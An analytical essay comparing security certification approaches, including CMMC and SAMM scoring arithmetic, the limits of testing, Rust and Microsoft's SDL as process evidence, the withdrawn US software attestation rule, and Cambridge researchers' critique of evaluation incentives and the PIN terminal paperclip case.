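The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has three levels. Level 1 covers basic protections, which contractors assess themselves and must meet in full. Level 2 covers 110 requirements in 14 families, according to *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a presentation from the department's chief information officer. The requirements come from NIST, the US standards institute. Depending on the contract, either the contractor or an authorised outside assessor checks compliance. Level 3 adds requirements for the most sensitive work, and a contractor needs a perfect Level 2 score before applying.

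The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, from the online version of the federal regulations, sets out how to calculate the Level 2 score. A contractor begins with 110 points and loses points for each requirement that it does not meet:

- It loses 5 points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the protected information. Failing to correct software flaws promptly falls into this group.
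- It loses 3 points if the gap has a specific and confined effect.
- It loses 1 point if the effect is limited or indirect.

Two requirements allow partial credit. One is multi-factor authentication, which means logging in with something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. A contractor loses 5 points if nobody uses it and 3 if only remote and privileged users do. The other is encryption, where a contractor loses 5 points for having none and 3 for using encryption that lacks federal validation.

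Scores can fall below zero because the worst gaps deduct more than one point each. If the two partial-credit requirements are counted at their full value, 44 requirements are worth 5 points, 14 are worth 3 and 51 are worth 1. The remaining requirement is a written security plan, which has no points value because the assessor cannot complete an assessment without one. A contractor with a plan and nothing else would score 110 − (44 × 5) − (14 × 3) − 51, or −203.

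A contractor that meets all 110 requirements receives final Level 2 status. One with a few gaps can receive conditional status if it scores at least 88 points, which is 80% of the maximum. Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, the contractor may postpone only 1-point requirements, except that it may also postpone replacing encryption that lacks federal validation. *CMMC Conditional Status*, by the security firm TrustedSec, lists several 1-point requirements that cannot be postponed, including escorting visitors and keeping logs of physical access. The contractor has at most 180 days to close the remaining gaps, a limit confirmed in the programme's contracting rule (Federal Register, 2025).

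Four imaginary contractors show how these rules combine. Their missing 1-point requirements are all ones that they may postpone.

| What the contractor lacks | Score | Level 2 result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 1-point requirements, and federal validation for its encryption | 110 − 10 − 3 = 97 | Conditional |
| Twenty-two 1-point requirements | 110 − 22 = 88 | Conditional |
| Twenty-three 1-point requirements | 110 − 23 = 87 | None |
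| Multi-factor authentication for ordinary users on the internal network | 110 − 3 = 107 | None |

The contractor with the highest score gets no status, because it is not allowed to postpone multi-factor authentication. This rule prevents a contractor from making up for a serious gap by doing well elsewhere, which is sensible if one serious gap is more dangerous than a dozen small ones.

The weights reflect a judgement about what an attacker could do, so they are more informative than a count of missing controls, but they do not measure attacks. The regulation describes the score as measuring "implementation status", and the calculation does not show how much less often attackers break into a contractor with 97 points than one with 88.

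Two contractors with 110 points may have different protections. A requirement counts as met if it does not apply to the contractor. It also counts as met if the contractor's security plan describes an "enduring exception" to it, such as test equipment that cannot run modern software, or if the contractor has a suitable plan for fixing a temporary deficiency and is making progress. A contractor with a working control can still lose points over its paperwork, because the assessor cannot accept drafts or unapproved policies as evidence.

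### Three maturity models

A maturity model gives an organisation room to improve by degrees. The successor to Carnegie Mellon's Capability Maturity Model, called Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), keeps its five levels. Code review, in which programmers check one another's work, illustrates how they differ:

1. **Initial:** Some programmers review code and others don't.
2. **Managed:** Each project plans its reviews and keeps track of them.
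3. **Defined:** The whole organisation has a standard way of reviewing code, which projects adapt to their needs.
4. **Quantitatively managed:** The organisation uses figures, such as the number of defects that reviewers find, to control the process.
5. **Optimizing:** It uses those figures to keep improving the process.

Trained appraisers read documents and interview staff to decide whether the organisation's practices justify a level. In the usual form of rating, the organisation must satisfy every practice area required for a level, so excellent code review does not make up for poor planning.

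CMMI was meant to make software projects more predictable in cost, schedule and quality. An organisation with a predictable process should know roughly how many defects to expect, and at the top two levels it has data to check this. The appraiser rates how the organisation uses that data but sets no maximum number of security flaws. A team could predictably produce software that is poorly protected against attackers because nobody had asked for anything stronger.

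Two later models deal specifically with software security. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) describes what companies do. Its first edition, published in 2009, listed the activities of nine companies with software security programmes, based on interviews with their staff. Later editions drew on many more companies, and the list has changed with their activities. Assessors interview a company's staff, record the activities they observe and compare the company with others.

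BSIMM also sorts activities into three levels, mainly by how common they are. Relatively few companies carry out level 3 activities, which may be difficult, new, or not worth doing for most companies. A company can learn from BSIMM that, unlike its competitors, it doesn't train developers in security, but it would need other data to find out whether the training reduces the number of flaws.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which prescribes 90 activities for companies. They fall under 15 security practices, such as threat assessment and secure build. Each practice has two streams, and each stream has one activity at each of three levels of maturity. OWASP chose the activities because it considers them good practice, whether or not many companies have adopted them.

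Companies can assess themselves. OWASP SAMM's guidance document *Step 2* offers a lightweight assessment based on answers to questions and a detailed one based on evidence. It recommends the detailed version only for those who need to be certain of their scores. The lightweight version takes less work, but a developer and a manager may give different answers about the same team, and neither has to provide evidence.

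### Working out a SAMM score

*SAMM Scoring* (Hovsepyan, 2025) gives a worked example for the secure build practice, which concerns how a team turns source code into a finished program. For each question, the team scores 0 points if the answer is "no", 0.25 if it is "yes" for some of the team's applications, 0.5 if it is "yes" for half of them, and 1 if it is "yes" for most or all of them.

| Stream | Question | Current score | Target |
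|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does the team have a full written description of its build process? | 0.25 | 1 |
| A | Does the build run automatically? | 0 | 1 |
| A | Does the team enforce automated security checks? | 0 | 0 |
| B | Does it know its dependencies well? | 1 | 1 |
| B | Does it handle the risks they bring? | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | Does it stop builds affected by vulnerabilities? | 0 | 0 |

A stream's score is the sum of its three answers, so stream A scores 0.25 and stream B scores 1. The practice score is the average of the two stream scores, (0.25 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.625 out of a possible 3. OWASP averages practice scores in the same way to rate larger parts of the organisation and then the whole.

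Hovsepyan warns against "score chasing". For example, a company that does not outsource its development has little reason to earn points for supervising outside developers. He therefore recommends setting a target for each activity and measuring the shortfall. The team in the example has shortfalls of 0.75, 1 and 0.5, a total of 2.25, against targets that add up to 3.5. It is about 36% of the way to its targets (1 − 2.25 ÷ 3.5). Exceeding one target does not make up for missing another.

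Three months later, the team has a written build process for most applications and has automated the build for half of them. Its practice score doubles to 1.25, about 71% of the way to its target. These changes did not necessarily remove any vulnerabilities. The team's targets for automated security checks and for stopping vulnerable builds are zero, so it could reach 100% and still release programs with known flaws. Hovsepyan chose the figures to demonstrate the arithmetic, and a real team might have good reasons to automate its builds first. But a team that sets its own targets can also raise its percentage by lowering them.

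Teams with equal scores can also differ in their exploitable flaws. A second team might have no written build process but know the dependencies of half its applications, handle the risks for that half and stop vulnerable builds for some of them. It would score 0 on stream A and 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 on stream B, giving a practice score of 0.625, the same as the first team's original score.

Suppose each team has eight applications that use the same outside component, and someone publishes a flaw in it that lets an attacker take control. The first team can list all eight but has no procedure for replacing the component. The second team keeps track of only four and replaces the component in those. If nothing else blocks the attack, the first team still has eight exploitable applications and the second has four.

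Even organisations that gave identical answers could show such differences, because one team may write more careful code or use better components. Because answering "most" earns full marks, an organisation with a perfect score may also have a neglected application, and one may be enough to let an attacker in.

OWASP SAMM's *Benchmark report* had only 30 submissions, and it acknowledges that this makes the data much less representative. A larger collection would help a company, such as a bank, compare its practices with those of similar companies. To learn which practices prevent break-ins, researchers would also need records of break-ins at the same companies.

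### The SOC 2 proposals of 2026

The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria, which date from 2017 and whose points of focus were last revised in 2022. It published a draft for comment in October 2026. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove some that are no longer necessary and add requirements in areas that need more attention. New points of focus would cover AI, including model monitoring, training data management, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and prompt manipulation (feeding a model input that makes it misbehave).

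The comment period ends on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier.

These changes would widen what companies and accountants consider but do little to make SOC 2 measure results. For example, an accountant might check that a company monitors its AI model for manipulated prompts, but the report might not include how often such prompts succeed. The AI additions are also points of focus, and the existing guidance does not require a company to address every one.

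In November the AICPA proposed a second update, this time to the criteria that management follows when describing its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These criteria include the rules on disclosing incidents, so they would be a natural place to ask for more data on outcomes. As announced, however, the proposal concerns how companies describe their systems, which is process evidence.

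The audit firm EY argues in *AI vulnerability discovery is reshaping SOC reporting* that AI is making vulnerabilities easier to find and that accountants will have to test controls more deeply. It suggests that a general statement that an organisation runs annual penetration tests and fixes the findings may no longer be enough. EY sells these examinations, so it has a commercial interest in more extensive ones. If accountants reported what the testers tried and how far they got, customers would learn something about resistance to attack that a SOC 2 report can currently omit.

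## The case for certifying how systems are built

In a 1974 analysis of Multics, an early multi-user operating system, Paul Karger wrote that a "tiger team" of hired attackers can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that none do. The evaluation laboratory atsec quotes the passage in *Reflections on Security Assurance* to argue that security has to come from careful development.

Many standards writers and software companies think security depends on how software is built. Howard Schmidt, a former executive director of SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure development, wrote that "software security comes from a secure development process". Supporters of this view point to the limits of testing and to evidence that certain practices prevent flaws. They also want someone to be responsible for security before anything goes wrong.

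### How much a run of successful tests can show

Suppose a tester runs a program n times, each time picking an input at random from those it will meet in real use, and the program never fails. Let p be the true probability that it fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The tester can rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is the one for which

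(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who report series of more than 30 operations without a death. A surgeon who has lost none of 300 patients can rule out a death rate above 1%, but not one of 0.5%.

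For software, the required number of tests grows quickly:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined this problem for software whose failure could kill people. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

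Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayesian reasoning, which updates an observer's prior beliefs on the evidence. An observer who begins with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore have to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds that the program will run for a billion more.

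Repairing each fault as it appears helps less and less. In one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later repairs remove faults that rarely cause them. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

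Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but raise other doubts, such as whether the test equipment would recognise a failure. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because what testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence available.

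Safety standards for software could not rely on failure rates alone. A 1992 draft of DO-178B, the standard for airliner software, stated that no existing method of estimating the probability of software errors was trustworthy enough for certification. It set no numerical target for errors and instead gave guidance on good practice and documentation. IEC 61508, a safety standard used in many industries, recommends stricter practices for more critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

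Littlewood and Strigini are also sceptical of this solution. An observer who can test a system for only 1,000 hours but needs it to have an expected life of around a million hours must already believe its expected life is close to that before testing starts. A good development process might justify that belief if it had produced reliable software before. But if a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability of success next time is only (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will fall short. Even that estimate is probably optimistic, since no two projects are quite alike. Littlewood and Strigini conclude in their 1993 paper that arguments from process alone can support "only modest claims".

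The mathematics shows that testing is insufficient for the most demanding requirements, but not that adding process evidence would be sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that some people were citing arguments like theirs to defend certification without numbers. They preferred to combine several kinds of evidence and admit how much doubt remained.

### Attackers do not pick inputs at random

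The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an attacker doesn't behave like a typical user. A firewall might fail only when a packet contains one particular 64-bit number. Three million random packets would almost certainly miss it, and the tester could correctly report a failure rate below one in a million for ordinary traffic. But an attacker who found the number by reading the code could get through every time.

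A tester also cannot use the number of failed break-ins as n, because a hundred attempts by one team with the same tools are not independent. The rule therefore gives a limit on accidental failures but not on successful attacks.

This makes testing look even weaker as evidence of security, which helps the case for certifying how systems are built. But it also weakens the part of that case that relies on a developer's track record, because attackers may use new methods against the next product.

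Littlewood and Strigini's later article suggests a way around the difficulty. They note that recommended practices mostly aim to avoid and remove faults, so the practices are better evidence that software may have no faults than that it has a particular failure rate. An attacker cannot exploit an absent flaw, however cleverly they choose inputs. A practice should therefore be judged by whether it reliably keeps out a given kind of flaw.

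### Memory-safe languages

The best evidence for certifying how systems are built comes from programming languages. In C or C++, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, and attackers can often exploit this to take control. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do this, and the running program checks for much of the rest. The link between using Rust and having fewer of these errors is therefore causal, not just a result of careful companies choosing Rust.

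Google has been writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, including Rust. According to ThreatDown, a security vendor, Google's count of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell 62%, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), a post by a member of Google's Android team, puts the share below 20% in 2025. An increase in other flaws could also lower the share, but it can't be the whole explanation because the count fell too.

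Google did not have to rewrite its old code to get this result, and the amount of memory-unsafe code was still growing. Google (2024) explains that vulnerabilities decay exponentially as people find and fix them, so most are in new or recently changed code. With a half-life of two years, for example, 1,000 flaws in old code would shrink to 125 after six years. If new code adds hardly any flaws, the total falls.

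Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million lines.

The count of one might be low by chance. For a count of one, the statistics behind the 3/n rule give an upper limit of about 4.7 flaws, or 0.95 per million lines, which is still about a thousand times lower than the figure for C and C++. The Rust code is also newer, so researchers have had less time to search it, and Google did not assign projects to languages at random. But these differences could explain the whole gap only if people were missing about 999 in every 1,000 flaws in the Rust code.

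The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust component, and Google fixed it before public release. The flaw was in code marked "unsafe", which developers use where the compiler cannot check everything. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Android's memory allocator would also have stopped an attacker from exploiting the flaw, so the language was not the only protection.

An evaluator can check which language a developer used by looking at the source code, so the choice of language is unusually solid evidence of how a system was built. A memory-safe language such as Rust addresses only one class of flaw, though. A Rust program can still let the wrong person log in, and more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory-safety flaws.

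### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Most development processes combine many practices, which makes the effect of each harder to isolate. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) grew out of a campaign in early 2002, when the company had its developers review their code for security. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how the SDL works. Lipner, who later wrote the history of the Orange Book, was then a security director at Microsoft.

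During design, a team lists what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it and what would prevent this, an exercise called threat modelling. While writing the program, developers scan the code with automated tools, review it by hand and feed the program malformed inputs to see whether it breaks (fuzzing). Before release, a separate security team does a final review. Engineers also take security training every year.

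The final review of a major product includes a penetration test, but Lipner and Howard say that such testing "is not the way to achieve security". If the testers find many flaws, the earlier work has failed, and the team should find out why instead of only fixing those flaws. This is a good argument for looking at process, because a penetration test can reveal that something went wrong, but a developer also needs to know which part of the work to change.

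Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to go through most of the SDL. Microsoft compared it with Windows 2000, which had earned EAL4 but had not gone through the SDL. Microsoft reported 40 security bulletins rated "critical" or "important" in the first 320 days after the release of Windows 2000, and 9 in the same period for Windows Server 2003. Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, gives 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, without stating the period. These are drops of 78% and 61%, so the size of the improvement depends on which count is used.

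Lipner and Howard also counted bulletins for SQL Server in the 24 months before and after an update that followed a security review, and for Exchange Server in the 18 months before and after a similar update. These comparisons have an advantage over comparing two versions of Windows because the product stays largely the same.

These figures have no control group. Outside researchers may have searched less hard in the later period, and Microsoft decided which flaws deserved a bulletin. Windows Server 2003 also had more features switched off by default, a deliberate part of the SDL, so the fall in bulletins does not show that programmers made fewer mistakes. Lipner and Howard call conclusive claims "premature", yet later in the same paper they write that experience demonstrates the SDL's success. Their first statement fits the data better. The large fall in serious bulletins is encouraging,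 and the SDL probably contributed to it, but these figures cannot show how much.

They cannot show which practices mattered either. Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most important, but Lipner and Howard present this as the team's opinion.

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) used automated scores for the security practices of open-source JavaScript and Python packages to predict how many vulnerabilities outsiders had reported in each package. The most useful predictors were active maintenance, code review, protection of the main code branch against unreviewed changes, and a published security policy. But the models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation between packages. This may be partly because reported vulnerabilities are scarce and can take years to surface. Popular packages may also have both better practices and more people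 looking for flaws, which would hide a real benefit of those practices.

The evidence is therefore strong for practices that make a specific mistake nearly impossible, but much weaker for general good practice. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini likewise found "little hard evidence" that the practices recommended in safety standards worked.

### Negligence and responsibility

A process check can be worthwhile even if nobody knows how many flaws it prevents, because it can catch plain negligence. For example, a software company might have no way for outsiders to report a vulnerability, or might let developers log in to its build servers with only a password. An assessor can find either problem in an afternoon, whereas a customer relying on outcome metrics might learn of it only after a break-in.

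A product certificate covers only one version. atsec points out that examining the development process gives some confidence in future versions as well, though it provides less information about any particular one. This may be a worthwhile tradeoff for software that changes every week.

The check also creates a record of who promised what. If a vendor states in writing that it scans every release for vulnerabilities and a customer later finds that it did not, the customer has a clearer complaint than if they had only found a flaw in the product, since nearly all software has flaws.

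Richard Smith, a computer scientist who used to work on product evaluations at a security company, makes a modest version of the case in Jackson's 2007 magazine column *The Common Criteria*. Smith thinks evaluations do produce more secure products, though they have never been able to ensure that a product has no flaws. "The current system isn't good, but it's better than nothing," he says. He cites studies in which a typical Common Criteria evaluation took two years and cost $250,000. A vendor might reasonably ask whether the improvement is worth that price, and the US government later tried a far cheaper approach.

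### The US software attestation rule

In May 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to improve the security of the software they bought. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) recounts, NIST responded with its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of recommended practices. In 2022 the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies to obtain a statement from each vendor that it followed these practices.

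CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency, contains the final form. The vendor attested that it consistently did the following:

- It developed and built the software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor authentication, encryption of sensitive data and monitoring for intrusions.
- It made a "good-faith effort" to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy.
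- It kept records of where its code and components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
- It checked for vulnerabilities before each release, had a policy for fixing them and ran a programme through which outsiders could report them.

The chief executive or an authorised employee had to sign the attestation "to the best of my knowledge", and a wilfully false statement could be a crime. Nobody at the company had to sign if the vendor attached an assessment by an approved outside assessor. The attestation also applied to future versions until the vendor told agencies that its practices had changed. A vendor that could not attest to everything had to explain what it did instead and submit a plan. The agency then had to ask OMB for an extension or waiver.

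The form thus closely followed the argument about responsibility but drew much less on the evidence about particular practices. Vendors did not have to use a memory-safe language or disclose how many vulnerabilities their checks had found. Two companies could both sign truthfully even if one released software with far more flaws than the other.

On 23 January 2026, OMB issued memorandum M-26-05, which withdrew the requirement. In the memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Russell Vought (2026) called the rule's procedures "unproven and burdensome" and said they "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also objected that they discouraged agencies from writing requirements to suit their own needs and did not account for insecure hardware. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write attestation into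 the federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

The memorandum kept process evidence rather than replacing it with outcome metrics. It told agencies to check vendors' security using "secure development principles" and let them keep using the form or the SSDF. They could also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck remarks in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back* that OMB dismissed the practices as unproven and then linked to them. This is slightly unfair, because Vought was criticising the "accounting processes" around the practices. An agency could value code scanning but see no point in collecting signed forms about it.

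Lipner, by then at SAFECode, replied that the attestation had not been especially burdensome. SAFECode's main concern had been that the form covered only some of the SSDF, which was nearly the opposite of OMB's concern. In Lipner's view, a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already and have records to show it, and the form did not ask for those records. A single attestation was valid across the government, and agencies got a common baseline without using scarce experts to write their own. If each agency now wrote its own questions, vendors would spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on security.

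The burden depends largely on the vendor. CISA estimated that the form took 3 hours and 20 minutes, very little time compared with a two-year evaluation. But Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive that it meant substantial paperwork for companies with many products and versions, and that some agencies sent further questions anyway. He said some even asked companies to attest to products long past the end of their supported life, which the companies could not do. Schwartz meant this as a criticism, but such requests were useful if they led an agency to discover that it was running obsolete software.

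James Lewis, a former government official, thought the real burden was vendors' fear of liability if they misdescribed their security. If he is right, part of what vendors disliked was the liability that made the form effective. Nicholas Leiserson, who worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House, defended the rule by saying it made claims easier to bring against vendors that failed to meet their obligations.

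The charge that the process was "unproven" is harder to answer. Neither Vought nor Lipner, in his reply, offered data on whether the rule had worked. Lipner's description suggests that the form changed little at well-run companies, which were already doing what it required. Its benefit would have come mainly from careless vendors that improved their practices before signing, or that lost federal business because they could not sign. None of the defenders quoted by Cybersecurity Dive named such a vendor.

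Lipner's argument for a common baseline does not depend on such cases. Schwartz, who was more critical of the old process, also warned that vendors' costs could rise without much gain in security if agencies set different requirements. Lipner urged agencies that still wanted attestations to base them on the SSDF.

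## The case that certification rewards paperwork over security

Checking how a vendor works is useful only if the checker has good reason to do it properly. Ross Anderson, Steven Murdoch and several Cambridge colleagues argued for years that checkers often lack that reason. In their view, the people who pay for a certificate can benefit from it whether or not the product is secure. Their argument uses theory from economics, and much of their evidence comes from bank cards.

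### How a market for certificates goes wrong

Their argument starts with buyers who cannot judge quality. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, borrows the economist George Akerlof's example of a used car market. Suppose 100 good cars are for sale, worth $3,000 each, along with 100 "lemons" worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks both kinds are equally likely will offer $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that, so only lemons remain, and the price falls to $1,000 once buyers notice.

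A firewall vendor that spends an extra million dollars on finding flaws has to charge more, but buyers cannot see what they would get for the money, and a rival that skipped the work can undercut it. *Assurance and Sustainability* suggests that the largest technology companies may employ enough specialists to assess such a product themselves, but that even the biggest banks do not.

Certification schemes try to solve this by having an expert check on the buyer's behalf. Anderson and Fuloria point out in *Certification and Evaluation* that this works only if a good vendor can get the certificate more cheaply than a bad one. They cite Ben Edelman's study of TRUSTe, which endorsed websites as trustworthy. Moore's *Economics* reports that Edelman found 5.4% of the certified sites distributed spam or malware, compared with 2.5% of all sites. The TRUSTe seal was cheap and easy to get, so weaker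 sites bought it and well-known brands didn't bother. A Common Criteria evaluation costs far more, so it won't necessarily have the same problem.

Another weakness of Common Criteria is that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Under the Orange Book, the National Security Agency evaluated products for the government's own use. This was so slow that products were out of date by the time they passed, but the evaluator had no reason to please the vendor. The later European criteria let vendors hire commercial laboratories, and Common Criteria kept the arrangement. Anderson calls this "the critical perverse incentive", because a vendor can shop around for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions or finishes soonest. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards have complained of losing business.

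Vendors can influence the requirements too. The 1999 protection profile from a group of cash machine manufacturers and their suppliers stated that it "has elected not to include any security policy", when it could have set out the attacks a machine should resist. But vendors sometimes want strict requirements. *Assurance and Sustainability* accuses smart card companies of pressing for a rule that developers work on systems cut off from the internet. The rule was a real nuisance for rival manufacturers of secure hardware that relied on cloud services, and Anderson thinks that was the purpose.

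### The certificate as a liability shield

Buyers may have little reason to object to lenient evaluations, because the manager who chooses a product is often not the person who suffers if it fails. Anderson observes that managers often buy from big-name suppliers even when they know the product is inferior, because this makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong. A certificate can similarly protect a whole company from blame.

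*Assurance and Sustainability* gives an example. Alice's company sells a security device to Bob's bank, and Charlie certifies it. Dorothy, a customer of the bank, defrauds another customer, Eve, and disappears. Eve asks the bank for her money back. Bob replies that the bank was not negligent because it followed industry standards and used a certified device. If the court agrees, Eve bears the loss.

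Bob therefore wants a certificate that a court will respect, and has little reason to ask how hard Charlie tried to break the device. Alice only needs to satisfy Charlie, who competes with other certifiers for her business. Eve would benefit from a stricter test, but she has no say in choosing the device or the laboratory.

This reasoning depends on the bank being able to pass on its losses. Cash machine fraud in the late twentieth century provides some evidence that this ability matters. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's claim had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. This fits the theory, but the countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

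A certificate can also make it harder for Eve to argue her case. If she faces a forged digital signature, she might ask the court to order the release of technical documents about the device that produced it, but the court may be less willing if the device is certified. Murdoch and colleagues say that banks have asked courts to rely on certification while withholding the reports, so a customer's expert could not find out what the laboratory had not tested.

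### The PIN-entry device and the paperclip

The group's best-known case concerns the terminals where British shoppers typed their PINs. As Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson explain in *Thinking inside the box*, the terminal has to send the PIN to the card, which checks it. In one popular model, the Ingenico i3300, the PIN and the card details travelled unencrypted along an internal line.

The protection profile required the terminal to resist anyone who tried to add a device for tapping PINs. According to Anderson and Fuloria, a successful attack on a single terminal was supposed to cost at least $25,000. But a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto the line to record the PIN and card details. A compartment at the back of the terminal could hold the recording equipment. The criminal could then copy the card's magnetic stripe and withdraw money from cash machines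 that did not yet read chips. In ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, the researchers list a bent paperclip, a needle and a short length of wire among their equipment.

In *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) blame both the design of the terminals and the way they were approved. The i3300 terminal never had a Common Criteria certificate, though people often describe it as certified. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it under a scheme run by APACS, the British banks' payments association, and no government agency had reviewed the work. APACS called such terminals "Common Criteria evaluated". GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for the British Common Criteria scheme, said the problem was not its responsibility because nobody had registered the evaluation with it.

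APACS had skipped the step meant to keep laboratories honest, so the case is weaker evidence against Common Criteria than it looks. But it shows that a name like Common Criteria can mislead people if nobody controls who uses it.

APACS rejected the criticism, telling Murdoch in written answers that "the evaluation process did not fail" because the terminals had passed at the level of protection the criteria required. It refused to name the laboratories or release the reports, and kept the terminals in use. It argued that the attack took more effort than the researchers thought, that it would be hard to repeat on enough terminals to make money, and that criminals didn't need it because they had simpler methods.

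These may have been good reasons to leave the terminals in shops, but they do not show that the i3300 met its profile, which required resistance to tapping even if other crimes paid better. APACS also said that the few known cases of tampering in Britain had not used this kind of attack, whereas Murdoch and colleagues wrote that criminals were already carrying out similar attacks on this model. APACS declined to disclose the number of cases or the losses, so outsiders could not check.

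APACS also refused to give the researchers newer terminals to test, on the grounds that they were not accredited evaluators. The accredited evaluators had reported no vulnerabilities that needed fixing.

Murdoch and colleagues compare the payment industry's practices with the advice of the 1970 Ware report and find several departures:

- Ware wanted experts to test a system on behalf of the authority responsible for running it. Manufacturers of payment equipment hire the laboratory themselves.
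- Ware advised caution about combining certified and uncertified parts. Certification is expensive, so companies often certify whichever parts are most convenient.
- Common Criteria omits the later checks that Ware wanted on installed systems. Murdoch and colleagues would add a fresh evaluation whenever criminals' abilities improve.

The Ware report did not discuss whether to publish evaluation results. It assumed that a single agency would be responsible for both the system and its security, and would therefore have the results. In a payment system, banks, card companies, suppliers and customers share the risk, and customers who never see the results may have to pay for mistakes in the evaluation. The paper accepts that there were good economic reasons for moving to commercial laboratories, but questions whether manufacturers should be free to choose the laboratory when other people have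 to rely on the result.

### Nine ways an evaluation can fail

Patel, the former evaluator, lists nine classes of failure, following the order of an evaluation.

| Class | What goes wrong | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary covers too much to document, or too little to be useful | Marketing staff or consultants draw it before checking what evidence exists |
| Profile conformance | The product lacks something the profile requires | The vendor picks a profile to enter a market before comparing it with the product |
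| Requirement coverage | The product does not behave as the security target claims | The vendor copies claims from an old version or a specification sheet |
| Assurance evidence | Documents and test records do not support the verdict | Staff treat records as a by-product |
| Cryptography | The vendor cannot validate or explain components it bought | Other companies built them |
| Functional testing | Some functions get much thinner tests than others | The design makes them hard to test |
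| Vulnerability analysis | A limited search misses flaws | Attackers have no such limits |
| Guidance | The instructions do not lead to the evaluated configuration, or it does not last | Writers never tried them on a new device |
| Drift after certification | The product and its settings change | The certificate covers one version in one configuration |

Patel attributes seven of these failures to decisions that vendors could make differently. The other two, vulnerability analysis and drift, come from the way Common Criteria works. The list draws on public documents and on one person's experience at one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and it includes no estimate of how common each failure is.

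A security certification can leave out important parts of a product. The IBM 4758, a device in which banks stored cryptographic keys, achieved the highest level under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. It had layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors to guard against physical extraction of the keys. But the evaluation did not cover the software that controlled what banks could do with the keys.

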